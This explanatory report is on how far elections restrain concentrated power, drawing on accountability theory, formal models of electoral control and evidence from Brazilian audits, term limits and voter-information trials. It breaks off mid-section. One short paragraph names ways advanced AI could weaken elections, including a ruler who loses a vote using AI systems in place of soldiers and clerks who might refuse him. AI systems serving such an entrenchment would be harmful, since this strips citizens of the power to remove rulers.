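# Elections as a check on concentrated power: how far the vote can constrain the powerful, and what advanced AI changes

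## What it means for an election to hold power to account

In an election, citizens choose who will hold public office for a limited time, after which the officeholder must win again or leave. Political theorists have long treated this need to win again as a check on power. It gives officials who want to stay a reason to avoid conduct that voters would punish, and it gives voters a peaceful way to correct a bad choice. People have long disagreed about how far this check can constrain those who hold a great deal of power. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems able to do much of the work that now takes skilled people, changes this debate because it may give both governments and the companies that build it power that voters find hard to check.

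Bernard Manin, Adam Przeworski and Susan Stokes, in their *Introduction* to a 1999 volume of essays on democracy, list three features that representative governments have shared for two centuries. Citizens choose their rulers by election. They may discuss, criticise and make demands at any time, but they cannot give the government legally binding instructions. Rulers must face the voters again at intervals. The founders of these systems expected them to somehow lead governments to act in the people's interest. According to Manin and colleagues, the founders did not know precisely why this would happen, and scholars still do not.

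### Accountability and its neighbours

In ordinary speech, people are accountable if they have to answer for what they have done. The legal scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability more exactly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into the same three steps of information, judgement and consequence. For example, a minister answers questions from a parliamentary committee, the committee forms a view, and she may lose her post.

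An election fits the pattern less well. It delivers a severe consequence and a judgement, though the judgement is only a yes or a no. Voters have to get their information from newspapers, courts, the officials themselves, and the opposition, which has its own reasons to watch the government and tell voters (truthfully or otherwise) what it finds. Much of what decides whether an election restrains those in power therefore happens before the vote.

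In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter of the same 1999 volume, James Fearon requires less for accountability than Bovens does. For Fearon, A is accountable to B if people understand that A has a duty to act on B's behalf, and if B has the power, under formal or informal rules, to reward or punish A for how he does it. A president who never explains himself, but whom voters can remove, meets this test. Elections make officials accountable in this sense because voters can refuse to re-elect them. The power to punish is not enough without the duty. Villagers may be able to drive off a bandit, but he is not accountable to them, because nobody thinks he works for them.

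Accountability is often confused with responsiveness and representation. Manin and colleagues distinguish the three by describing policymaking as a sequence. People have interests, form preferences and send signals (votes, opinion polls, demonstrations); politicians adopt policies; the policies, together with circumstances, produce outcomes; and voters then keep the government or dismiss it. Responsiveness is the link between signals and policies, so a responsive government does what citizens have asked for. Accountability is the link between outcomes and the voters' decision. Representation is the link between interests and outcomes, so a representative government produces outcomes that serve people's interests.

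A government can represent voters without being accountable or responsive to them. A dictator who happens to want what the people want represents them, but they cannot remove him. A party might also win office by promising economic security, then discover that its predecessors hid an empty treasury. If it switches to austerity, it is no longer responsive to the vote that put it in office, but it may be serving the voters well. Voters cannot see the government's accounts, so they have to decide whether to believe an excuse that any government would like to make.

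Representation is also the hardest of the three to pin down, since there may be no single thing that "the majority" wants. Manin and colleagues give an example of 100 voters who differ over social and military spending. The status quo beats raising both budgets by 45 to 36, with the rest indifferent. Raising only the military budget beats the status quo by 51 to 49, but raising both beats raising only the military budget by 52 to 48. Whichever of the three the government picks, one of the others would beat it in a vote. Accountability is a narrower question and easier to handle, because one need not settle what voters all want before asking whether they can remove an official.

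### Punishing the past and choosing the future

Voters can use elections to sanction or to select. Sanctioning means voting to punish or reward past conduct, which gives officials a reason to behave well before the election. Selection means voting for whichever candidate looks likely to govern better, regardless of the effect on incentives. Suppose an honest and competent mayor faces a challenger who seems even more able. A voter who sanctions would keep the mayor to reward her record, while a voter who selects would replace her. Voters can no longer use the threat of losing re-election to discipline officials in their last permitted term, so they have to rely on having chosen well when they elected them.

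Voters have only one vote with which to choose the better candidate and to reward or punish the incumbent. In the first chapter of *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, Przeworski, Stokes and Manin (1999) argue that these two uses conflict. If voters will replace a well-behaved incumbent whenever someone better appears, good behaviour does less to keep him in office, so he needs a larger reward to go on behaving well. He therefore takes more of what economists call rents, meaning here anything that officials gain or pursue at the public's expense. In the extreme case, voters believe every challenger is better than every incumbent. No incumbent can then win re-election, so each takes all he can in a single term, which gives voters every reason to remove him. Przeworski and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched, but they point to Ecuador and Poland, where challengers promised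 to expand the economy, won, did the opposite, and lost to new challengers who made the same promise.

Przeworski and colleagues find Fearon's case that voters want to select good politicians persuasive, but add that voting "to keep them honest" also seems ingrained in democratic culture. The two aims probably conflict less in practice than in theory. Przeworski and colleagues cite the political scientist Larry Bartels's finding that an American president's past performance predicts his future performance, so a voter who cares only about the future still has to look at the record. And if voters want politicians who can resist temptation, voting out an official who gave in to it serves both aims.

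The distinction between selecting and sanctioning still matters for restraining power. If voters only try to select good officials, an official has a reason to behave only where misbehaviour would show them what sort of person he is. He will lose no votes for an abuse that they put down to bad luck or expect from every politician. Voters who sanction could punish him for that abuse, provided they find out and he wants another term badly enough. The formal model of deterrence depends on those two conditions.

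### Rousseau's complaint and Schumpeter's reply

The best-known attack on elections as a way to hold power to account is in *Deputies or Representatives*, a chapter of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762). Rousseau wrote that the people of England thinks itself free but is badly mistaken, since "it is free only during the election of members of parliament" and is nothing once they have their seats. He held that law expresses a people's general will, and that nobody can will on another's behalf. Deputies could therefore be stewards at most, and any law that the people had not ratified in person was void. More frequent elections would have done little to meet this objection. He did allow representation in the executive, which only applies the law.

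The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), accepted much of the description but did not share the complaint. He rejected the theory that the people hold definite opinions on each question and elect representatives to carry them out. In his account, the people's role is to produce a government, and democracy is the method by which individuals gain the power to decide "by means of a competitive struggle for the people's vote". That role includes evicting a government, but he thought electorates normally do not control their leaders at all "except by refusing to reelect them". He acknowledged that public anger sometimes brings down a minister between elections, but he considered this contrary to the spirit of the method.

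Rousseau and Schumpeter largely agree that citizens do not govern between elections. Rousseau concluded that they are therefore unfree, and Schumpeter that democracy had never been able to offer more. Both passages leave out the effect of anticipation. A member of parliament who expects to face voters in two years may act differently today, and to the extent that he does, citizens have some power between elections. Whether Rousseau was right that the English were unfree between elections depends a good deal on how strong this effect is.

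### Checks that do not wait for an election

Few constitution-makers have been willing to rely on elections alone. In *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788 during the campaign to ratify the United States Constitution, James Madison called dependence on the people the "primary controul on the government" but wrote that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". Each branch of government would have the legal means to resist the others, and its members would have a personal motive to use those means because their own standing depended on that of their office. The federal system added a second layer, in which state and national governments would check each other. Madison wrote that men would need no government if they were angels, and his design did not rely on anyone's good character.

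The modern name for such precautions is horizontal accountability. The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell (1998), in *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, used the term for state agencies with the legal power, will and ability to act against possibly unlawful conduct by other parts of the state. Their actions range from routine oversight to criminal penalties or impeachment. Courts, legislatures, auditors and ombudsmen are examples of such agencies. Elections, together with free speech and a free press, provide what O'Donnell called vertical accountability, in which citizens hold the officials above them to account.

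Horizontal accountability deals with acts that may break the law, and it can begin the day after the act. Voters have to wait for the next election, but they need no legal grounds to dismiss a government. They may do so over a lawful blunder or, in an example from Przeworski and colleagues, because the national team failed to qualify for the World Cup.

O'Donnell became interested in the subject because of countries that had one kind of check without the other. In 1998 nearly all of Latin America held reasonably fair elections, but he considered horizontal checks weak everywhere in the region except Costa Rica, Uruguay and perhaps Chile. In many new democracies he found leaders and citizens who believed that voters choose a president, the president governs as he sees fit, and unhappy voters can choose another one next time. This is close to Schumpeter's account of what elections do, but these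 leaders used it as a reason to push courts and auditors aside. Most of the people O'Donnell talked to were not crooks. They thought they were serving the public good and saw the formal rules as obstacles to get round. If he is right about them, countries need agencies that can stop even well-meaning leaders. One agency is not enough, because an auditor's report may move public opinion but in major cases usually needs a court or a legislature behind it.

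### Who holds concentrated power

In this report, concentrated power means the ability of one person or a small group to make decisions that bind or greatly affect many others who cannot readily refuse. This is broader than what Madison feared, a "gradual concentration of the several powers in the same department", meaning public powers in one branch of government. A president who can send citizens to war has concentrated power. So may the owner of the only newspaper in a region, or the head of a company whose software everyone must use to find work. Voters have a different relationship with each of three kinds of power holder.

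- **Elected officials** are the people whom voters can remove directly.
- **Appointed officials**, such as judges, generals, central bankers and heads of agencies, are within reach only through the elected officials who choose or supervise them. Sometimes the distance is deliberate. Madison gave two reasons for not insisting that the people choose judges as they choose other officials. The work needs particular qualifications, so the method of choice should be the one that best secures them; and judges with permanent tenure would in any case soon lose all sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.
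- **Private owners and executives** are within reach only through law. They do answer to somebody: in Fearon's examples, chief executives are accountable to their boards and boards to their stockholders. A member of the public who holds no stock has no such claim. What she can do is vote for a legislator, who may pass a law, which a regulator or a court may then enforce against the company.

One person can belong to more than one kind, as a media owner who wins office does. Influence can also run the other way along the third route, from companies to the legislators who might regulate them. Przeworski and colleagues give the example of the American sugar subsidy of the 1990s. It cost each citizen about $5.75 a year, less than it would have cost to find out about it, and brought the industry about $1.5 billion. The 61 senators who supported it had received an average of $13,473 from the industry's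 political fund, compared with $1,461 for the 35 who opposed it. Those averages do not show whether the money changed votes or went to senators who already agreed.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about elections can put these materials together into an argument with five premises.

1. **Votes are rare.** Officials decide things every day, and voters judge them every few years. In the late 1990s the average term was 3.7 years for legislatures and 3.9 for presidents, according to Przeworski and colleagues.
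2. **Votes are bundled.** One vote for one candidate or party covers many separate decisions, so a voter cannot punish one of them without passing a verdict on all the rest.
3. **Owners shape what voters see.** Voters judge conduct that they mostly know at second hand, and the people who own the channels of news can influence what reaches them.
4. **Private power is not on the ballot.** No election removes the owner of a company.
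5. **Removal depends on the loser leaving.** A vote against a ruler takes effect only if he goes, or if others make him go.

The sceptic concludes that the vote cannot, by itself, restrain people who hold concentrated power. Each premise describes a separate way to escape the vote's control, and a ruler or an owner needs only one that works, so refuting a single premise does not defeat the argument. The first four premises are matters of degree, so much depends on how rare elections are, how many issues each vote bundles together, how much influence the powerful have over the vote, and how far their power lies off the ballot.

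Advanced AI may make it harder for elections to hold power to account. Governments that use it could make more decisions, and make them faster, between elections, so each vote would have to cover more decisions. If citizens come to learn about politics from AI assistants, the companies that run the assistants will influence what they learn. Those companies may also grow powerful enough to affect most people's lives, though their executives never stand for election. Until now, a ruler who lost an election has needed soldiers, police and clerks to stay in power, and any of them might refuse. With AI systems to do their work, he might need very few of them.

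## How the threat of defeat restrains officials, and the evidence that it does

The sceptical argument has force only if the vote restrains officials. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have modelled how it could. In these models, an official who wants another term compares what he can gain by misbehaving now with what he would lose if voters removed him. Voters try to set their demands so that he gains more by behaving well.

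### The bargain between voters and an incumbent

In *The Control of Politicians* (1973), the economist Robert Barro imagined a country whose citizens all want the same amount of public spending. The officeholder would rather spend more, because he can overpay contractors and get some of the money back as campaign contributions, business for his law firm or the promise of a job, all of which Barro calls political income. Voters respond by setting a ceiling on spending, and they re-elect him only if he stays under it.

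He can therefore take as much as possible for one term and go back to ordinary work, or keep to the ceiling, take less, and still hold office next term. If he has one more term in prospect, he keeps to the ceiling when

political income given up now < discount × (full political income + salary − pay outside politics).

The right-hand side is what he would lose next term if defeated, discounted because the loss comes later. Voters do best by lowering the ceiling until he is almost indifferent between staying under it and taking everything. If they lower it any further, he gives up on re-election and takes everything.

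Suppose, for illustration, that an official could take 100 a year unchecked, that his salary equals his pay outside politics, and that he discounts the future at 5% a year. Under Barro's formula, he can keep about 18 a year with four-year terms and about 26 with six-year terms, because defeat is further off. Voters have cut his takings a great deal, but they still have to let him keep something. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, likewise explains that voters leave the politician just enough rents to make losing office a threat.

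A higher salary makes an official easier to control because he then loses more if defeated, and Barro concludes that the public should generally pay more than the minimum needed to fill the post. Whether the official hopes for one further term or five makes no difference. At each later election, voters would again push him until he was nearly indifferent between complying and losing office, so the extra terms add nothing to what he stands to lose now.

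In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, the political scientist John Ferejohn (1986) saw that the lack of any threat of defeat in a last term could stop elections from restraining officials in any term. Voters who know that they cannot control an official in his last term will not elect him to it. He then has no reason to behave in the term before, so they will not elect him to that one either, and so on back to the first term. Barro suggested that political parties could solve this problem by rewarding retiring officials with later appointments. Ferejohn assumed that the contest goes on forever, and suggested that readers think of the competitors as parties.

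His larger change was to let officials hide what they do. In Ferejohn's model, the incumbent first learns how favourable circumstances are (whether trade is booming, for example) and then decides how much effort to make. Voters see only how well off they end up, which depends on both effort and circumstances. They ignore campaign promises, because nothing binds a candidate to keep them, and re-elect the incumbent if their own well-being reaches a fixed standard.

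The incumbent makes just enough effort to meet the voters' standard, provided the burden of that effort is no greater than the discounted difference in value to him between being in office next term and being out of it. In a slump, meeting the standard may take more effort than staying in office is worth to him, in which case he makes none and waits for voters to dismiss him. Incumbents give up too often if voters set the standard too high, and do too little if voters set it too low.

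Ferejohn works out a simple case in which circumstances are equally likely to fall anywhere in their range and the cost of effort rises in proportion to the effort. Under the best standard voters can set, governments win re-election only half the time. Voters vote out every government that faced bad circumstances, and they are right to, because they cannot tell an unlucky government from an idle one.

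The model also implies that voters have less control in a two-party system, because a beaten party expects to return to office before long and so has less to fear from losing. Voters may lose control altogether if each cares only about his own share of what the government hands out. The incumbent needs only a majority, so he can leave out whichever voters ask for most. To avoid being left out, each voter asks for slightly less than the others, until everyone asks for nothing. Voters can avoid this by judging the government on how the country as a whole has done, but they have to agree on a common measure, and Ferejohn expects incumbents to tempt groups of them away from it.

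Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a mistake in Ferejohn's solution. Voters do better with a standard that starts high and becomes more lenient than with the same standard in every term, which Ferejohn had thought best. The prospect of easier terms later makes office more worth keeping, so the incumbent works harder at the start. In the corrected solution, an incumbent still works only because he wants to stay in office.

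### The deterrence condition

These models share a logic that can be written as one inequality. Suppose an official is thinking of steering a contract to a friend, which would bring him a gain of R. The next term is worth V more to him than being out of office, and he discounts the future by a factor δ, between 0 and 1. His chance of re-election is q if he behaves, and falls by p, to q − p, if he commits the abuse.

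Behaving well is worth δ × q × V to him. Committing the abuse is worth R + δ × (q − p) × V. Taking one from the other, he has no reason to commit the abuse when

**R ≤ δ × p × V.**

This is a simplification for this text, and neither Barro nor Ferejohn writes it in this form. In Barro's model, p is effectively 1 because voters see everything and always carry out their threat. In Ferejohn's model, R is the effort the incumbent saves by giving up.

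Let V be 100 and δ be 0.8. If an abuse would cut the official's chance of re-election by 50 percentage points (p = 0.5), the threat of defeat deters any abuse worth up to 40 to him. If p is 0.05, it deters only those worth up to 4, even though the office is just as valuable and the official just as patient.

The value of p can easily be low because it is the product of several chances. Somebody has to discover the abuse, the news has to reach voters, they have to blame this official for it, they have to care enough to change their votes, and enough of them have to do so to change the result. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, p is about 0.03. An official who is in a very safe seat or is sure to lose has a p close to zero whatever he does.

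R is the value of the abuse to the official, which may bear little relation to the harm it does. A mayor who takes a small bribe to approve an unsafe bridge has a small R, so even a weak electoral threat might stop him. A president who could use the police to cripple the opposition has a very large R. The inequality includes only the vote and omits other restraints, such as conscience, party discipline and prison. If a court may also punish the official, the expected penalty is added to the right-hand side, and the law deters some abuses that the vote alone would not. The following sections cover what lowers p or δ, what raises R, and what removes the threat of defeat.

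### Why voters might not carry out the threat

Ferejohn deliberately made all the candidates in his model identical, so a voter loses nothing by dismissing an incumbent who fell short. Fearon objects that real candidates differ. Suppose a governor has let a friend's firm overcharge the state, and the only challenger is plainly less able. No vote can undo the overcharging, so a voter who cares only about the next four years should keep the governor. If the governor could foresee this, the threat of defeat did not restrain him. Fearon argues that even a small difference between candidates is enough to make a forward-looking voter pick the better candidate instead of punishing the incumbent for past conduct.

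The threat of defeat still restrains officials to some extent, because a dishonest governor has a reason to act like an honest one while voters are making up their minds about him. The effect should be strongest on politicians voters do not yet know well. It weakens once a politician's reputation has settled, because one more good or bad year will not change many opinions.

In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita show in a series of models that with this kind of discipline, better-informed voters sometimes get worse government, and some kinds of voter irrationality improve it. This can happen because the incumbent adjusts his behaviour to the voters he faces. If voters could learn from some other source whether a governor was honest, a dishonest one would gain nothing by acting honestly and might as well exploit the office. A voter angry enough about the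 overcharging to choose a worse governor rather than reward this one makes a poor choice on election day, but if the governor had known there were many such voters, he might have kept his friend away from the contract.

So theory alone cannot settle how large p is. It depends on whether real voters punish, and whether officials believe that they will.

### Brazilian mayors and the audit lottery

This is hard to test because voters usually learn about corruption in places that differ in other ways too, such as having a lively press or a strong opposition. A Brazilian anti-corruption programme happened to avoid this problem because it chose municipalities by public lottery. From 2003 the federal government sent auditors to the chosen municipalities to see how they had spent federal money. Between 10 and 15 auditors spent about ten days in each one, checking accounts, inspecting building works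 and hearing complaints. The government sent the findings to prosecutors and the local legislature, posted a summary online and gave it to the media.

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2008) saw that the lottery had also decided which voters would read an audit before the municipal elections of October 2004. They studied 373 first-term mayors who could run again. Auditors had reported on 205 of them before the vote and on the other 168 only after it. The later reports gave the researchers audit findings that voters had not had at the election, so they could compare mayors with the same number of violations whose reports came out before and after the vote.

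They counted three kinds of violation: rigged procurement, diversion of funds, and paying above the market price. One Bahian town paid 5 million reais for about nine kilometres of road that should have cost 1 million. The contractor had no construction experience and had given the mayor and his family an apartment worth 600,000 reais. At least 73% of the municipalities had some reported corruption.

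On average, the audits made no clear difference to whether mayors were re-elected. Re-election rates were 3.6 percentage points lower where the report came out before the vote, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The effect depended on what the report said. Where auditors had found two violations, publication before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points, or about 17%. With three violations, the reduction was almost 14 points. Local radio made these losses larger, and it also helped clean mayors, whose chances rose by 17 points where there was a station to broadcast the results.

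Ferraz and Finan explain the pattern by what voters already believed. Most voters seem to have assumed some corruption and punished only mayors who turned out to be worse than that. The number of violations was not random, and corrupt towns may differ from honest ones in ways that affect how people vote. But the estimates held after adjusting for differences in education, population, political competition and other factors. The result is impressive partly because earlier studies of the United States House of Representatives and of Italy had found that corruption charges did little damage to incumbents.

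The finding is also weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks. The auditors examined spending from 2001 to 2003, most of which took place before anyone knew of the lottery, so the mayors could not have held back for fear of it. The chance of an audit was also small. By the election, the government had published reports on 376 of the roughly 5,000 municipalities in the draw, or about 7%. A mayor who had known those odds in advance, and expected three violations to lower his chance of re-election by 14 points if he was audited, would have put the added risk at about one percentage point. With V at 100 and δ at 0.8, that risk deters only an abuse worth less than 1. Voters will punish some of the corruption they hear about, but the programme needed something besides voters to change how mayors behaved.

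Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, tested whether audits changed how mayors behaved. By then the lottery had drawn some municipalities more than once, so they could compare places that had been audited before with places facing their first audit. Corruption was about 8% lower where there had been an earlier audit. Past audits also raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%. Using a model of mayors' choices fitted to the data, they concluded that most of the fall in corruption came from the consequences mayors expected other than losing votes. The audits deterred mayors mainly because a report might lead to prosecution, which supports Madison's argument that elections need auxiliary precautions.

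### Officials who cannot run again

Term limits offer a more direct test, because they set V close to zero for some officials and leave it unchanged for others. If the threat of defeat restrains officials, those in their last permitted term should behave worse than those who can run again.

Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, applied this test to the Brazilian audits. Brazilian mayors may serve two consecutive terms, and those who could still run again misappropriated 27% fewer resources than those who could not. Second-term mayors have already won twice, so they may be abler politicians or more practised at stealing, which could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore also compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and the gap remained. The effect was larger where people had less access to information and where judicial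 punishment was less likely, although one would expect voters to restrain mayors less there. A plausible reason is that courts and the press restrain mayors in their last term too, so elections add less where these institutions are strong.

The 27% figure is the best single estimate of how much the threat of defeat reduces plain theft. That is a large reduction for a vote held once every four years, but mayors who had to face the voters still took nearly three-quarters as much as those who did not. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because a second-term mayor can hope for some other office and so still has some reason to care what voters think.

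Evidence from American governors is older and more mixed. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Timothy Besley and Anne Case studied governors from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending rose in the last permitted term under Democrats, but there was no such pattern under Republicans. The finding shows that elections change what governors do, but it is weaker evidence that they prevent abuse, because a governor who raises taxes when he no longer needs votes may be neglecting the public or may be doing what he always thought right. The effect faded when researchers added later years.

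James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) found a reason for the fading. Many states that once limited governors to one term later allowed two. Governors limited to one term and governors in the last of two both lack the incentive of re-election, but the second group has already been re-elected and has learned the job. As two-term limits became common, the benefits of selection and experience increasingly hid the loss of incentive. To separate these effects, the researchers first compared governors who had served equally long. Growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under those who could run again. They then compared governors with the same right to run, and found the same advantages under re-elected governors as compared with first-term ones. Elections seem both to motivate governors, as in Ferejohn's account, and to select better ones, as in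 Fearon's.

### Telling voters and finding no effect

If voters punish corruption once they learn of it, then telling them more should make elections work better. Many charities and aid agencies have acted on this belief. In Metaketa I, research teams tested it by running similar field experiments in several countries and agreeing beforehand how to combine the results. Agreeing in advance matters because researchers otherwise tend to publish the trials that worked and leave the rest unpublished.

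The teams planned seven trials and completed six: two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. Shortly before an election, each team gave a random selection of voters information about how their politicians had performed. Some handed out leaflets on misspent money, while others showed videos or sent text messages. Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) reported the combined result in *Information, Accountability, and Cumulative Learning*, and found no evidence overall that the information changed how people voted or whether they voted. This held whether the news was better or worse than the voter had expected.

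Individual trials were a little more encouraging. In one of the Ugandan trials, Mark Buntaine and colleagues (2018) sent text messages about irregularities in district budgets. People who learned of more irregularities than they had expected reported voting for their councillor about 6% less often, and those who learned of fewer did so about 5% more often. The messages had no visible effect on votes for the council chair, who was better known and about whom voters had other sources of information.

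The Brazilian trial is the hardest to reconcile with the audit study, because it took place in the same country and dealt with the same sort of wrongdoing. Researchers in the state of Pernambuco used flyers to tell voters whether official auditors had rejected their mayor's accounts. In a survey, people said they would punish a hypothetical mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but the flyers about their real mayor had no detectable effect.

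One of several possible reasons why the audits moved votes and the flyers did not is that the audits were public and the flyers were private. When auditors reported on the small town of Viçosa in Alagoas, the challenger printed the findings in pamphlets and displayed them on a large screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the auditors, according to Ferraz and Finan. A voter who picks up a flyer at home does not know whether anyone else has seen it, and she has no neighbour to discuss it with and no candidate reminding her of it every day.

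Timing may matter as well. The Metaketa teams reached voters in the last weeks before the vote, when many had already decided. Some of the Brazilian reports came out more than a year before the election, which gave rivals time to decide to run and prosecutors time to open a case. Voters are more likely to forget an early report by election day, but an opposition with something to gain can keep reminding them of it.

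How much the news surprised voters probably explains part of the gap too. The audits had no clear average effect either, and only reports of fairly heavy corruption hurt a mayor. In Mexico, where voters already thought badly of their mayors, leaflets about misspending could help an incumbent whose record was less bad than people had feared. But surprise cannot explain the whole gap, since the Metaketa teams measured what voters expected and still found no effect when the news was worse than that.

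Ferraz and Finan's estimates may also be somewhat too high. They rest on 373 mayors, and fewer than 6% of the sample had more than four violations. Six coordinated trials with a plan fixed in advance deserve considerable weight against one study, even an excellent one. But the trials tested leaflets, videos and messages from outsiders. They did not test what happens when a whole town learns the same thing and a rival campaigns on it, which is how voters usually hear about a scandal. For now, it seems reasonable to think p can be substantial when the news is bad, public and taken up by an opponent, and is close to zero when any of these conditions is missing.

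### Punishing officials for bad luck

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels (2016) made a more radical attack on the idea that voters hold officials to account. They argued that voters punish incumbents for hard times without asking whether the government had anything to do with them, and called this blind retrospection. Much of their evidence concerned droughts and floods, though their most famous case concerned shark attacks.

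In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey within twelve days, and visitors fled the beach resorts at the height of the season. President Woodrow Wilson could do nothing about the attacks. Achen and Bartels estimated that his vote share in the beach counties that November was still about three percentage points lower than earlier voting there would have predicted.

In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) used data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. They also showed that the 1916 estimate became smaller and less certain when calculated in other reasonable ways, and they traced a second result, for individual beach towns, to errors in the data. Achen and Bartels defended their finding in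 a reply, *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, arguing that their critics had run statistical comparisons with too little regard for the politics of the places and elections they studied.

Fowler and Hall have the stronger argument on the narrow question. By the original count, New Jersey has only four beach counties, and an estimate based on four counties in one election is weak evidence. But their test across all attacks is less decisive than it sounds. Most fatal attacks killed one swimmer and did not hurt summer trade, so the test shows little about what happens when an attack does damage a local economy. The wider claim about droughts and floods does not depend on the shark attacks.

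If Achen and Bartels are right, voters often punish officials for bad luck. In Ferejohn's model, voters have to do this because they cannot see what the government did. Voters in 1916 did not have that excuse, because they could have worked out that Wilson did not cause the shark attacks, although they might fairly have asked what his government did to help the resorts afterwards.

Punishing officials for a drought can also weaken deterrence by lowering V. An official who expects to lose votes over a drought whatever he does still loses more if he is caught stealing, so p need not change. But future terms are worth less to him because he may never serve them, so the vote can deter only smaller abuses. Good officials also lose their posts over events they did not cause, which makes elections worse at keeping good officials and removing bad ones.

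Voters' ability to tell good government from good luck may vary among voters and countries. *Research Explores How Voter Capacity Shapes Democratic Outcomes*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, describes work by the political scientist Miriam Golden, who compared economic growth with re-election rates within countries. She found that higher growth helped incumbents win again only in countries where most people can read. Golden uses literacy as a rough measure of voters' ability to judge performance. Literate countries also differ from others in many ways, including richer media and stronger parties, so the comparison cannot show that literacy itself makes the difference. If literacy or something like it does matter, officials whose voters have little means of judging them gain or lose few votes by how well they govern.

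## Why rare elections leave most decisions unpunished

Voters who want to punish an abuse have to wait for the next election, and most democracies hold elections only every four or five years. Titiunik (2015), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, counted 38 democracies with a single-chamber parliament, and 36 of them elect it for four or five years. Of 30 with two chambers, only the United States elects its lower house as often as every two years, and some upper houses have eight-year terms.

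Governments now decide far more between votes than they did when their election calendars took shape. According to *Democracy on Mars 2*, an essay on the design of democratic institutions, the United States federal government employs about a thousand times as many people as in the early republic and spends more than ten thousand times as much, though staff and spending are crude measures of how much a government decides. A citizen who votes every four or five years in three contests, each with two serious candidates, supplies less than one bit of information a year, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Because one such answer can end a career, even this little information could restrain officials a good deal, provided they fear the next vote throughout the term.

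A long gap between elections weakens officials' fear of being voted out. They worry less about a punishment that is years away, and voters forget or give little weight to what officials did early in their terms. The gap also gives officials time to make decisions that will be irreversible by the next election.

### Delay, forgetting and irreversibility

Each effect enters the deterrence condition, R ≤ δ × p × V, at a different place.

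The further away the next election is, the lower δ, the weight an official gives today to its outcome. Suppose an official values anything a year away at 90% of its value today, the next term is worth 100 to him, and an abuse would cut his chance of re-election by 50 percentage points. A year before the vote, the threat of defeat deters abuses worth up to 45 to him. Four years before the vote, that limit falls to about 33, and ten years before, to about 17.

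These figures hold the value of the next term fixed, but a longer term is worth more to the official. If office is instead worth 25 a year, the threat of losing the next term deters a single abuse committed just after an election when the gain is up to 19 with two-year terms and up to 31 with six-year terms. If he can repeat the abuse every year, longer terms deter less, as Barro's formula showed for four-year and six-year terms. Long terms therefore weaken control most when abuse is repeated.

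When voters forget an abuse, they reduce p, the fall in the official's chance of re-election, and this can weaken deterrence more than delay does. In the earlier example, the official's next term is worth 100 to him. If an abuse in his first year lowers his chance of re-election by only 10 points by election day instead of 50, the threat deters only abuses that gain him less than 7, instead of less than 33. Even a perfectly patient official would have little reason to hold back in his first year if he expected voters to have forgotten the abuse by the fourth.

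An official's gain, R, can be larger when a decision can't be reversed. A favour to a friend's company might be worth 8 a year to the official. If it lapses at the end of a four-year term, it is worth about 27 to him in total, and a threat of 33 deters him. If no later government can ever take it back, it is worth 80, so the same threat doesn't deter him. If deterrence fails and an official sells an ancient forest to loggers, voters can remove him at the next election but can't restore the forest.

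### Why the last year counts most

The best evidence that voters forget comes from the economy. American presidents, or their parties' candidates, do well when the economy is growing in the election year, and growth in the first three years of the term makes little difference. YouGov's *Why The Recent Economy Matters* (2012) puts the period that matters at the six months before election day.

In *Substituting the End for the Whole*, Healy and Lenz (2014) asked people how they judged a president's economic record. Most said they weighed all four years about equally, with slightly more weight on the later ones. Healy and Lenz then showed people graphs of the economy in each year of a president's term without naming the president. Participants consistently preferred the economy of Bill Clinton's first term, which ended better, to that of Jimmy Carter's term, even though total growth was higher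 under Carter.

After more than two dozen such studies, Healy and Lenz concluded that voters want to judge the whole term but cannot easily find out how it went. News reports give the latest growth and unemployment figures, so people unknowingly judge the whole term by its end. Patients similarly remember a painful medical procedure as less painful if its last few minutes were mild. When the researchers gave participants total growth over the term, they stopped giving the last year extra weight.

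That last result suggests that better reporting could repair some of the damage. But the people in the survey were looking at a graph with nobody campaigning at them, and experiments on informing voters in real elections suggest the effect would be smaller outside the survey. Other researchers, including Wlezien (2015) and Stiers, Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2020), think voters give more weight to earlier years than this work implies.

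Voters' bias towards the last year lets early misconduct go unpunished, and it also gives a government a reason to save good news for the end of its term, or to manufacture some. In 1971 and 1972 President Richard Nixon pressed the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy before the election. Nixon won in a landslide, and critics later blamed the policy for the high inflation that came after the vote, when voters could not choose another president until 1976.

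Economic growth may be an extreme case, since no one can trace it to something a president did on a particular day. Voters may remember a theft better. But an incumbent who runs unopposed has less to fear from his early years in office, because no one has a reason to review them.

### Senators and judges as the vote comes near

If officials believe that voters judge them mainly on the end of their term, they should behave differently as it approaches. The United States Senate is a good place to test this because senators serve six-year terms and a third of the seats are up for election every two years. When the Senate votes on a bill, some members are therefore close to an election while others are years away from one.

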